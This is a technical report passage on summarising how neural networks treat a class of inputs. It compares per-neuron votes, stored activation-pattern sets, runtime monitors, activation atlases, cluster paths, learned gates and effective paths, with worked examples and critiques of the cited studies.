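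| Input | Pattern (a, b, c, d) | Function the network computes there |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | y = 2x1 + 2x2 |
| (1, −0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | y = 0 |
| (4, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | y = 3x1 + x2 − 6 |

At δ = 0.6, the vote marks a, b and c as on and d as off, because at least two of the three inputs agree on each neuron. The class pattern is (1, 1, 1, 0), which no input in the class has. It sets every neuron to on or off, so it determines a linear function, y = 4x2, which the network doesn't use for any of the three inputs. The pattern lists the paths through b and c as active, although only the input (4, 1) switches on both neurons.

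This pattern has zero coverage, so anyone who measured coverage would notice the problem. A high threshold also protects against it. With two hidden layers and δ = 0.99, any path the pattern lists as active is active for at least 98% of the class.

### Neurons with the same state in every class

In the 20-point example, neuron 3 is off for every point of both classes, so the vote fixes it as off in both class patterns at every threshold. Such neurons make a class pattern look more detailed and raise the apparent agreement within the class, but they don't distinguish the class from others.

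As the threshold falls, more neurons can be fixed to the same state in both classes' patterns. Neuron 1 is on for all ten points of class 0 and eight points of class 1, so at δ = 0.8 the vote marks it on in both patterns. Two of the six fixed neurons then have the same state for both classes.

Geng and colleagues compared the class patterns of the MNIST digits in pairs and found large overlaps. At δ = 0.99, between 76% and 84% of the fixed neurons of the digit 0 also appear in the pattern of each other digit. They do not say whether an overlapping neuron must have the same state in both patterns. But at δ = 0.50 the vote fixes every neuron, so the overlap would be 100% if states did not matter. The reported overlaps are only around 90%, so the figure must count only neurons whose states agree.

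For the digit 0, this leaves 16% to 24% of the 751 fixed neurons, or roughly 120 to 180, to distinguish it from any one other digit. Some of these have the opposite state in the other digit's pattern, and others are free there. The pairwise figures don't determine how many neurons have the same state in all ten patterns, because each pair may share a different set.

Padding can be useful to someone who wants to prove something about a region of inputs. Neuron 3 may well be on somewhere else in the plane, and fixing it as off then narrows the region by excluding inputs unlike any of the 20 points. But a neuron that is off for every class adds little to a description of the paths the network uses for one class, because it mostly shows which paths the network doesn't use at all.

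### Checks on a voted pattern

The most direct check for padding is to run the same vote on the inputs of all classes together, giving each class equal weight. In the example, neuron 1 is on for 18 of the 20 pooled points and neuron 3 for none, while the other four are each on for 10 to 12. At δ = 0.8, the all-class pattern marks neuron 1 on and neuron 3 off, and leaves the rest free. Removing these two neurons from the class 1 pattern leaves neurons 2, 4, 5 and 6. The shorter pattern covers nine of the class's ten points instead of seven and still has no false matches.

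It matters whether a class's pattern and the all-class pattern give a neuron the same mark, not just whether both fix it. Suppose a neuron is off for one class out of 1,000 and on for all the others. The all-class pattern marks it on, even at δ = 0.99. The exceptional class's pattern marks it off, so it may be the most informative neuron in that pattern. For the other 999 classes it counts as padding, although it separates each of them from the exceptional class.

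Shuffling the labels shows how often chance alone would fix a neuron. We assign the labels to the recorded patterns at random, keep the class sizes the same, repeat the vote many times, and count how often each neuron gets the mark it has in the real class pattern. For class 0 at δ = 1, the results for the 20 points can be worked out exactly:

| Neuron | Mark in class 0 pattern | Share of shuffles that give the same mark |
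|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 23.7% |
| 3 | off | 100% |
| 4 | on | 0.0005% |
| 5 | off | 0.0005% |
| 6 | on | 0.006% |

Neuron 1 is on for every point of class 0, but it is off for only two of all 20 points, so nearly one random group in four would also have it on for every point. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 clearly depend on the class. In a network with 1,000 neurons, about ten would pass a 1% test by chance, so the cutoff needs to be much stricter than 1%. For large classes such as the MNIST digits, random groups have nearly the same shares as the pooled data, so shuffling adds little to the comparison with the all-class pattern.

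Resampling shows which marks depend on the particular inputs in the class. We draw as many inputs as the class has, with replacement, and repeat the vote. At δ = 0.8, neuron 1 is exactly on the threshold for class 1, and the vote marks it on in only about 68% of these samples. We should not interpret a mark that changes this often.

Resampling cannot show whether a neuron had the same state for all n inputs only by luck, because it will have that state in every resample too. Its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence, for large n), which is 0.05% for 6,000 images. For ten points the exact limit is 26%, so even the marks at δ = 1 in the small example are weakly supported.

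The remaining check is to measure coverage and false matches on held-back inputs, since at δ = 1 coverage of the training inputs is always 100%. In the breast cancer network, test coverage was 81.40% for one class and 80.28% for the other, close to the training figures of 78.11% and 83.06%. Coverage should always be reported with false matches. In the 20-point example, a pattern that fixed only neuron 3 would cover all of class 1 but also all of class 0.

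## Combining patterns as sets, averages or clusters

A vote treats each neuron separately, so the class pattern doesn't record which states occur together. It also gives a single description of the class, even if the class contains several kinds of input that the network handles differently. Storing whole patterns preserves the combinations of states, and sorting the inputs into groups reduces the mixing of different kinds of input in one description.

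### Which states occur together

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) give a small example in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*. Their network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs x1 and x2 is 1. It has two hidden neurons: x3 is on if at least one input is 1, and x4 is on if both are. Yerrapati and colleagues write the inputs and hidden neurons as a row of four entries, which they call a neural code. Each row of the table gives the code for one pair of inputs.

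| Class | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unanimous vote on the codes of class 1 gives (*, *, 1, 0). This matches the two codes of class 1, but also (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0), which no input produces because x3 is off when both inputs are 0 and x4 is on when both are 1. The pattern therefore omits the rule that defines the class, which is that exactly one input is 1.

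However, the first two entries are input values, not neurons. The two hidden neurons have the states (1, 0) for both inputs of class 1, so a vote on these neurons alone would lose no information.

The same loss can occur with hidden neurons. In the small network from the beginning of the report, suppose a class consists of the inputs (1, 2), with the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), and (1, −0.5), with the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0). A unanimous vote gives (1, *, *, 0), which again matches four patterns. No input produces (1, 0, 0, 0), because c must be on when a is on and b is off. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) occurs at (2, 1), for example, but its linear function differs from those the network uses for the two inputs of the class.

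### Different kinds of input in one class

A vote loses more information if neurons specialise in parts of a class. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, found such specialisation in artificial data. Each input is a row of 500 numbers that contains random noise and one of 30 motifs, each made of five active entries. They divided the motifs into two classes and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to tell the classes apart. The training labels gave the class but not the motif.

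Peiffer and colleagues then looked at the neurons with the largest weights to the output. During training, each neuron's average sum before ReLU rose for the motifs of a class that already gave it a high sum, and fell for the other motifs of that class. Some neurons ended up separating motifs within a class more strongly than they separated the two classes. Different motifs produced high sums in different neurons, so the network divided the class among the neurons.

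The effect disappeared when they removed ReLU, used only one hidden neuron or reduced the noise. In these cases, the neurons separated the two classes without regard to motifs, and accuracy was only about 80%. Their explanation is that a few noisy inputs that resemble the other class cause most of the remaining error later in training. Correcting the errors on these inputs weakens each neuron's response to the motifs that already activate it only weakly, and other neurons make up for it.

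Suppose a class has 15 equally common motifs, and a neuron is on for only five of them. It is off for two thirds of the class, so a vote leaves it free at any threshold above 0.67. The class pattern would then leave out the neurons that specialise in particular motifs. The study doesn't show how common such neurons are in image networks, because it used artificial data and a single hidden layer, and measured average sums instead of on/off states.

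### Storing the patterns as a set

We can keep the combinations by storing every pattern that the class's inputs produce. Yerrapati and colleagues call this set the allowed code space of the class. For class 1 of XOR, it contains two of the 16 possible codes, and the other 14 are forbidden.

They also express the set through equations. We treat each on/off state as the number 1 or 0 and calculate with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The neural ideal of the class is the collection of all polynomials in these numbers that equal 0 for every allowed code. A few of them, called generators, are enough to derive the rest. For class 1 of XOR, Yerrapati and colleagues give four:

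- x4, which is 0 if x4 is off
- 1 − x3, which is 0 if x3 is on
- 1 − x1 − x2, which is 0 if exactly one input is 1
- x1x2, which is 0 unless both inputs are 1

The fourth generator is unnecessary. If both inputs are 1, then 1 − x1 − x2 is −1, which equals 1 in this arithmetic, so the third generator already excludes that case.

The first two generators each concern one neuron, like the entries of a class pattern. The third concerns two entries at once, a relationship that a vote cannot represent. For the two-input class in the small network, the corresponding rules are that a is on, d is off, and exactly one of b and c is on. These rules contain the same information as the stored set but can be shorter and easier to read.

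Finding the rules takes much more computation for larger networks, because the construction starts with one polynomial for each forbidden pattern. Yerrapati and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with 80 hidden neurons, which allow 2^80 (about 10^24) patterns. They give no neural ideal for any digit and leave the problem of many neurons to later work. Instead, they interpret each neuron by averaging the images that switch it on.

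### When a set determines the class

According to one of their theorems, the network assigns an input to a class if and only if the input's code satisfies all generators of that class, meaning that the code is in the class's set. Neither direction of the theorem holds in general.

An input whose code is in the set is guaranteed to belong to the class only if no input of another class has the same code. The proof assumes this, although inputs with the same pattern can get different predictions, as (2, 1) and (3, 2) did in the small network. The theorem holds for XOR because all four inputs have different codes.

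The other direction holds only if the set contains the code of every possible input of the class. But the paper's procedure builds the set from training inputs, and new inputs can have new codes, as Cheng and colleagues found on MNIST.

Recording more neurons makes it less likely that two classes share a pattern, but also makes unseen patterns more common. Since almost every training image has its own full pattern, a set of full patterns would probably match few new images of the class, if any.

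A second theorem in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* states that, for some number N0, every sample of at least N0 training inputs of a class gives the same neural ideal as all of them together. The proof adds the inputs one at a time in a fixed order. The set of patterns can only grow and has a limited size, so it eventually stops growing. This argument is correct for that order, but the proof then applies the same N0 to every other sample of that size.

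Suppose a class has 1,000 training inputs, and one of them has a pattern that no other input shares. The other 999 inputs give a smaller set of patterns, so N0 has to be 1,000. The theorem is then only trivially true, because the whole training set gives the same result as itself. More generally, if the rarest pattern occurs m times among n inputs, the smallest N0 that works for every sample is n − m + 1. The proof gives no way to calculate N0 in advance, and no N0 rules out new patterns outside the training data.

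It is useful to estimate how often new inputs will have a pattern outside the recorded set. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts this chance at roughly the share of recorded inputs whose pattern occurred exactly once. If 480 of 6,000 recorded images have a pattern that no other image shares, about 8% of new images from the same source will have an unseen pattern.

### Monitors that warn about unfamiliar patterns

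Engineers use stored patterns to monitor networks in operation. A classifier assigns every input to some class, even an input unlike anything in its training data, and the probability it outputs can be misleading. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, ran 10,000 pictures of clothes through a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95.

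Cheng and colleagues stored the activation patterns for their monitor in sets, one for each class. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor checks whether the input's pattern is in the predicted class's set, and gives a warning if it isn't.

Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a branching series of questions, each about whether one neuron is on. If two series of answers leave the same possibilities for the remaining neurons, the diagram merges the two branches. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. However, the diagram can become very large, and they put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. In larger layers, they monitor only the neurons with the greatest effect on the class's score. In the last hidden layer, these are the neurons with the largest weights to that score, whether positive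 or negative.

Accepting only exact matches would produce too many warnings, so the monitor also accepts any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance γ (gamma) of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons on which they differ. If the only stored pattern is (0, 0, 1), setting γ to 1 adds (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) to the accepted set. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern adds 40 others at γ = 1 and 820 at γ = 2.

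Enlarging the set loses some of the information that a set preserves. In the XOR example, γ = 1 adds six codes to the two of class 1, including both of the impossible codes that match the vote. It still excludes the codes of class 0, but γ = 2 adds those too, so the monitor would never give a warning.

On MNIST, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 per 10,000. The table converts Cheng and colleagues' percentages into counts per 10,000 images. The last column follows from their figures, although they don't state it.

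| γ | Warnings | Warnings about actual errors | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (10.7% of warnings) | 37 (31% of errors) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (21.9%) | 75 (63%) |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (31.7%) | 100 (84%) |

At γ = 2, almost a third of the monitor's warnings are for images the network misclassified, which is about 27 times the network's overall error rate. But the monitor misses 84% of misclassified images, because their patterns are close to those of correctly classified ones. A familiar pattern is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is correct. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Cheng and colleagues used the same validation images to judge which γ was suitable.

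In the stop sign monitor, raising γ from 0 to 3 lowered the share of images that triggered a warning from 32.92% to 4.58%, and raised the share of warnings that flagged errors from 10.13% to 54.54%. We can't calculate how many errors the monitor missed, because the traffic sign network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 classes.

Later monitors store and compare patterns in other ways. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a method by Olber and colleagues (2023) that keeps the patterns in ordinary arrays and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them at once. Olber and colleagues also apply it to convolutional layers by reducing each channel first.

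A method by Yan and colleagues (2022), which the same survey describes, is close to a vote at δ = 1. It selects the neurons whose sum before ReLU is always positive or always negative for a class, and gives a warning only if more than a fixed number of them deviate. The same tolerance might help with class patterns, where a single deviation prevents a match.

### Value ranges and robust monitors

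Some monitors store the lowest and highest output of each neuron in the training data, and warn if any neuron leaves that range. This preserves some information about the size of the outputs but, like a vote, treats each neuron separately. For the inputs (1, 2) and (1, −0.5) of the small network, a is 3 and 0.5, while b is 0 and 1.5. The ranges are 0.5 to 3 for a and 0 to 1.5 for b. For the input (2, 1), a is 3 and b is 1. Both values are in range, so the monitor gives no warning, although neither recorded input produced a similar combination. One remedy in the survey by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan is to sort the inputs into clusters and store separate ranges for each cluster.

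Tiny changes in an image, such as slightly different lighting, can also cause false warnings. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* proposes calculating, for each training input, how much each monitored neuron's activation can change if the input values change by up to Δ. If a neuron stays on one side of its threshold, the monitor stores that state. If it might cross the threshold, the monitor accepts both states. This guarantees that no input within Δ of a training input will cause a warning.

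The guarantee can make the monitor accept more than necessary. For example, if each value of the input (2, 1) in the small network can change by up to 0.5, the sum of a is between 2 and 4, so a is on. The sum of b is between 0 and 2, so b may be on or off. For c, the simplest method, which the paper uses, subtracts the highest b from the lowest a and the lowest b from the highest a. This gives a range of 0 to 4, so the monitor accepts both states of c. But a and b depend on the same two inputs, and a − b equals 2x2, which is at least 1 for all the allowed inputs, so c is always on.

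In a test on a laboratory race track, the robust monitor lowered the rate of false warnings from 0.62% to 0.125%. According to the paper, which gives no detection rates, the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. The paper also mentions that some monitors without false warnings gave hardly any warnings.

### Counts and averages

Counts and averages take little space, and they work for networks with many neurons. Researchers have mostly used them to visualize what a network responds to.

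In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) summarise the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the image classifier InceptionV1. For each image, they take the largest output in each channel of a layer and express it as a share of the total for that layer. They then mark channels from the largest share down, stopping before the combined share exceeds 3%. If the largest shares are 1.2%, 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.6%, they mark the first three, which add up to 2.9%. Finally, they count how many images of the class each channel was marked for.

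This method, called activation aggregation, counts how many images of the class have a given channel among their strongest. A low count doesn't mean that the channel is off. A channel could be on for every image of the class and still have a count of 0, because it is never among the strongest.

Hohman and colleagues also count connections. For each channel, they record the five channels in the previous layer that add most to it at any position. They combine the counts into a graph of the most important channels and connections for the class. For the tench, a kind of fish, the graph contains a channel that responds to hands holding a fish. This suggests that people in the photographs help the network recognise the tench.

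The graph records strong connections between pairs of channels, but not longer chains. Suppose half of the images have a strong connection from channel P to channel Q, and the other half have one from Q to R. The graph then contains the chain P → Q → R, although no image has both connections.

Averaging the outputs themselves can produce values that the network would never compute together. For the inputs (1, 2) and (1, −0.5) in the small network, the average outputs are 1.75 for a, 0.75 for b and 1.5 for c. But if a were 1.75 and b were 0.75, c would be 1. The average score of the two inputs is 3, while the score calculated from the average first-layer outputs is 2.

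The problem is smaller if we average only similar outputs, as in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). To build an activation atlas, the method records the outputs of all channels in one layer at one random position for each of one million ImageNet images. It arranges the records on a flat map with similar ones close together, divides the map into cells, and averages the records in each cell. It then generates a picture that would produce roughly this average in the network, and labels the cell with the class the average supports most.

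To describe one class, we can highlight the cells of an activation atlas that support it. For fireboats, a middle layer of InceptionV1 has separate areas for windows, cranes and water. A single average would blend these features together. But each image contributes only one position, so the atlas doesn't record whether the same images contain all three features. The area for windows also supports "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat". An atlas covers only one layer and can only include features that occur in the sampled images.

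Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether experts recognise what such pictures represent. They made atlases for a transformer network that classifies microscope images of tissue, and four pathologists labelled the generated pictures. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for broad groups of cancers, 0.58 for nine types of tissue and 0.11 for subclasses of cancer. For real images of the nine tissue types, it was 0.75.

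Experts also agreed less on real images of similar cancers, so part of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the classes. Gustav and colleagues warn against reading the pictures as faithful reconstructions of how the network makes decisions. Agreement among pathologists shows only that they recognise the same thing in a picture, not that the network uses it.

### Clusters of inputs

Bäuerle and colleagues group inputs by their activations, which can separate different kinds of input within a class. But each group applies to only one layer, and inputs in the same group may fall into different groups in the next layer.

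*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups inputs by their activations in each of several layers. It uses k-means, which finds a chosen number of centres and assigns every input to the nearest one. An input's cluster path is the list of its clusters across these layers, such as 2 → 5 → 1. The path lists clusters rather than individual neurons, so two inputs with the same cluster path can have different active paths.

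To test the method, they trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs but gave it a misleading clue. Most cat images had a red patch and most dog images a blue one. The network classified 96.5% of test images with the same clue correctly, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. Three cluster paths covered almost all of the 10,000 images they examined:

| Cluster path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
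|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

The clusters follow the colour of the patch even more closely than they follow the animal. About 91% of the cats have the second cluster path. If a neuron were in the same state for all of them, a vote at δ = 0.9 would fix it in that state. The class pattern for cats could then mostly describe the network's response to a red patch, without showing that 8% of the cats belong to a different group. The cluster paths show this division, but someone still has to look at the images to find the cause.

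Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured faithfulness, their term for how well cluster paths predict the network's output. For a network that sorts faces into five hair types, they trained a separate classifier to predict the network's output from the cluster path alone.

| Clusters used | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
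| All layers, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final layer | About 90% |

The earlier layers contain information that five clusters in the final layer leave out, but the rise from 81% to 90% comes entirely from dividing the final layer more finely. That layer is closest to the output, so we learn little from the improvement about how the network reaches its answer. Clusters can also predict well even if the network doesn't use the distinctions between them.

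Small changes to an image affect its cluster path more than they affect the network's prediction. The table gives the share of layers in which an image stayed in the same cluster, and what Kroeger and Bindschaedler call accuracy. This apparently measures how often the prediction stayed the same, because it is 100% for unchanged images even though the network classifies only about 87% of test images correctly.

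| Change to the image | Same cluster | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 90% | 93% |
| Rotation by 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift by up to 5% of the image size | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Rotation by 10°, and scaling by up to 10% | 87.2% | 93.7% |
| All three geometric changes | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that rotation and scaling cause a drop to 78%, but shifts have the largest effect in their own results. This fits the problem described earlier, that moving a feature changes which convolutional units are on.

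The method also works for larger networks. A test on a transformer network trained on ImageNet used 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 in the final one. This allows 800,000 cluster paths (20 × 20 × 20 × 100), of which 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. A short list of cluster paths can therefore describe many images, but not the whole dataset.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also used a different kind of cluster to detect unfamiliar images. Their detector reduces each layer's outputs to six numbers, including the maximum, mean and variance, and groups the inputs by these numbers. It gives a warning if an image's path through the clusters is rare among the training images.

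The detector was tested on three networks, each with seven collections of unfamiliar images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 6% to 7% of the unfamiliar ones. The best of three older methods accepted between 21% and 65%, depending on the network.

This result warrants caution because the older methods date from 2017 and 2018, and the comparison doesn't include any monitor based on activation patterns. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also chose the number of clusters using images from one of the seven test collections, and two of the other collections contain only noise. At this setting, 5% of familiar images cause a warning, while *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* considers even 1% too many for autonomous driving. The six numbers also don't record which neurons are on, so the detector's success is not evidence that activation patterns identify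 unfamiliar images.

### Combining clusters with votes, and the costs of each method

We can also sort the inputs of a class into clusters and hold a separate vote in each. For XOR, two clusters give the codes (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) and no others. A single cluster gives the ordinary class pattern, and a separate cluster for each pattern gives the stored set. The number of clusters has to stay small enough that each vote includes many inputs, because even a unanimous vote of a few inputs is weak evidence.

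| Method | Keeps | Loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each neuron | The usual state of each neuron | Which states occur together, and less common kinds of input | One counter per neuron |
| Set of exact patterns | Every recorded combination of states | Sizes of outputs, and any match with inputs whose patterns are new | Up to one stored pattern per input |
| Set enlarged by Hamming distance | Combinations of states, with up to γ differences | The distinction between recorded and similar patterns | A decision diagram, practical up to about 200 neurons |
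| Value ranges | The lowest and highest output of each neuron | Which outputs occur together | Two numbers per neuron |
| Summit | How often channels and pairs of channels are among the strongest | On/off states, positions and longer chains | One run per image, with extra calculations for the pairs |
| Activation atlas | Averages of similar outputs in one layer | Which outputs come from the same image, and links between layers | Many images, and a generated picture for each cell |
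| Cluster paths | The sequence of clusters across layers | States of individual neurons, and differences within a cluster | Clustering in each chosen layer |

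## Describing a class by the neurons that contribute to its score

If a neuron is on, a vote counts it the same whether it adds much or little to the class's score. In the small network from the beginning of the report, where y = 2c + 3d, neuron d is on at both (4, 1) and (3.01, 1), but it adds 3 to the score at the first and only 0.03 at the second. This difference can't be recovered once a vote has combined the two inputs.

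Some methods first select the neurons that contribute most to the result for each input, then combine these selections across many inputs. There are far too many paths to score each one exactly, so these methods score neurons, channels or connections instead.

### Learned gates

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, look for the channels that an image classifier needs to reach its prediction for one image. They leave the network's weights alone and learn one extra number, called a gate, for each channel:

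1. Set every gate to 1, and multiply each channel's outputs by its gate.
2. Run the image and compare the class probabilities with those of the original network.
3. Adjust the gates to reduce the sum of two terms. The first is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which grows as they move apart. The second is 0.05 times the sum of all gates, which pushes gates towards 0.
4. Repeat this 30 times, keeping every gate between 0 and 10.
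5. Among the versions that still give the original prediction, choose the one with the lowest sum. If there is none, set all gates back to 1.

The channels with gates above 0 form the critical data routing path of the image. This report would call it a pathway, since it contains many paths. The procedure needs no label, and it preserves the network's prediction even if that prediction is wrong.

In VGG16, an average of 13.51% of the channels remained. Two simpler methods, which repeatedly removed the weights or channels with the smallest values until the prediction changed, left about 89%. With gates, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 88.54% of images, compared with 89.99% without them. The rate for the single highest-scoring class couldn't change, because the procedure requires the prediction to stay the same. In their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues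 report that 22.43% of channels remained in AlexNet and 12.02% in ResNet-50.

A channel can have a gate of 0 even if it had an effect in the original network. At the input (3, 2), the small network has a = 5, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 0, and the score is 8. If we set b's gate to 0 and a's gate to 0.8, c is still 4 and the score is still 8. But b was on in the original network, and it lowered the score by 2. The gates describe a smaller network that gives the same answer but may compute it differently.

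To compare images, Wang and colleagues join each image's unmodified gate values into one row of about 4,000 numbers. They then sort the images of a class into clusters with similar gates, rather than merging the rows into a single description of the class. For the tench, the fish whose *Summit* graph contained a channel for hands, one cluster shows the fish from the side and another shows anglers holding it. A third contains unusual images, including one that is rotated.

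Four hundred online workers also judged groupings for 100 classes. In 52% of cases, they found the images within a group more alike when the groups came from gates. In 22%, they found them more alike when the groups came from the outputs of the last pooling layer, and in 26% they saw no difference.

The gates can also help detect adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. The usual measure of detection is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 1 to 10 training images per class, detectors based on the gates reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.92 on VGG16 and 0.91 to 0.93 on ResNet-50, but only 0.72 to 0.78 on AlexNet.

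These results are for attacks that targeted a randomly assigned wrong class. If the wrong class resembles the right one, as when an attack makes the network label a tabby cat as a "tiger cat", the gates of the two images are hard to tell apart.

### Effective paths and their union

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, avoid learning anything for each image. They work backwards from the predicted class and keep the connections that account for a set share of each neuron's value:

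1. Start at the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each output of the layer before by the weight of its connection to this neuron, and rank the products from the largest down.
3. Keep the fewest products that add up to at least a share θ (theta) of the neuron's value. Qiu and colleagues use θ = 0.5.
4. Do the same for every neuron at the start of a kept connection, layer by layer, until the input.

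The result is the image's effective path, which is also a pathway and usually contains many paths. In the small network at (4, 1), c adds 4 to the score and d adds 3. Since c alone supplies more than half of the total of 7, the rule drops d. The value of c is 5 − 3 = 2, and a contributes the 5, which is more than half of 2, so a is enough. The value of a is 4 + 1 = 5, and x1 contributes the 4, so x1 is enough. The effective path is x1 → a → c → y.

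The same steps at (2, 1) give the same path, although the two contributions of x1 cancel there. The path doesn't show this cancellation because the rule ranks positive products first and stops once they reach the target, so it never selects b.

An effective path records only whether each connection belongs to it, so Qiu and colleagues can combine the paths of a class's images by taking their union, which contains every connection in the path of at least one correctly classified training image. They argue that gates can't be combined this way because their values vary continuously. We could average the gates, but the average might not describe any image in the class, as with averages of neuron outputs.

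A union can only grow as we add images. Suppose a method selects from four neurons, P, Q, R and S, for five images of one class:

| Image | Selected neurons | Union so far | Selected for more than half of the images so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, R | P, R | P, R |
| 2 | P, Q | P, Q, R | P |
| 3 | P, Q | P, Q, R | P, Q |
| 4 | P, Q, S | P, Q, R, S | P, Q |
| 5 | P, Q | P, Q, R, S | P, Q |

After four images, the union contains every neuron, so it is no longer informative. The frequency count drops R after the second image and never includes S. With thousands of images, even a very rare selection will almost certainly enter the union. If the method selects a connection for one image in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance that it appears in a union of 6,000 images is about 99.8%. However, R might be important for an uncommon kind of image, and a frequency count discards such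 neurons along with those selected by accident.

In practice, the unions contained much less than the whole network. Qiu and colleagues combined the effective paths of all training images from all classes, and the result included 13.8% of the connections in LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, and 41.7% of those in Inception-v4. The table lists the other three networks alongside the figures for gates.

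| Network | Channels left by the gates, average per image | Connections in the union for all training images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 20.5% |
| VGG16 | 13.51% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 22.2% |

One column measures channels and the other measures connections. Keeping 13.51% of the channels in each of two neighbouring, fully connected layers would keep only about 1.8% of the connections between them, so 17.2% of the connections could involve far more than 17.2% of the channels.

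Qiu and colleagues compare classes using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both unions divided by the number in either. It averaged about 0.5 between pairs of digits in LeNet. The digit 1 was the most distinctive, with an average of about 0.35, while 5 and 8 were the most similar, at 0.6. If two unions are equally large, an index of 0.5 means that two thirds of each one's connections also belong to the other, so the paper understates the overlap when it describes 0.5 as 50% common paths and 50% distinctive ones.

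Their detector for adversarial images measures how much of an image's effective path lies inside the union of paths for the predicted class. This share is almost always close to 1 for normal MNIST test images and mostly lower for adversarial ones. The detector also traces an effective path from the class with the second-highest score. In an adversarial image, that is often the true class, so an unusually large share of this second path lies inside that class's union.

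For attacks that may produce any wrong class, AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50, and mostly 0.85 to 0.86 on AlexNet, with one attack at 0.82. An attack on AlexNet that aimed at a particular wrong class was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.94. In most comparisons, a simple linear detector based on effective paths did better than the best detector based on gates. Extracting effective paths was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds per image on AlexNet, compared with 106 seconds for gates. But these were all standard attacks, and none was designed to keep the image inside the union of the wrong class, which an attacker who knew about the detector could try to do.

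### Neurons scored jointly across layers

The two methods described so far score channels or connections in convolutional networks. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) select one neuron per layer in transformers that classify images. (This is a different group from the one that introduced gates.) They consider only neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, not attention. Their method doesn't depend on whether a neuron is on, so it also works with smooth activation functions such as GELU.

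The researchers first scored each neuron separately and found that the highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in some of the layers. Two networks with almost identical structure but different training had nearly opposite distributions of these neurons across their layers. A list of the best individual neurons could therefore skip layers that the signal has to pass through, so the researchers scored neurons together, taking one from every layer.

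To score a set of neurons, the method sets their outputs to 0 and raises them together to their actual values in 20 equal steps. At each step, it measures how steeply the probability of the correct class rises with each neuron's output. It adds up these slopes for all the neurons, averages the totals over the steps, and multiplies that average by the sum of the neurons' actual outputs.

With 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, there are about 10^42 ways to choose one neuron per layer, which is too many to try. The search instead picks the first-layer neuron with the highest score, then the second-layer neuron that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on. This takes 36,864 evaluations but can miss the best combination. The search also doesn't check whether each chosen neuron passes a signal to the next, so the result may not be a path in the strict sense.

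The joint score multiplies the sum of the neurons' outputs by the sum of their slopes, so it isn't the amount of probability that the neurons account for. Suppose two neurons have outputs of 2 and 1, and the probability is 0.1 times the first plus 0.3 times the second. The neurons account for 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, but their joint score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This probably explains why the average score for one network was 1.0086, although no probability can change by more than 1. The score can still be useful for ranking neurons.

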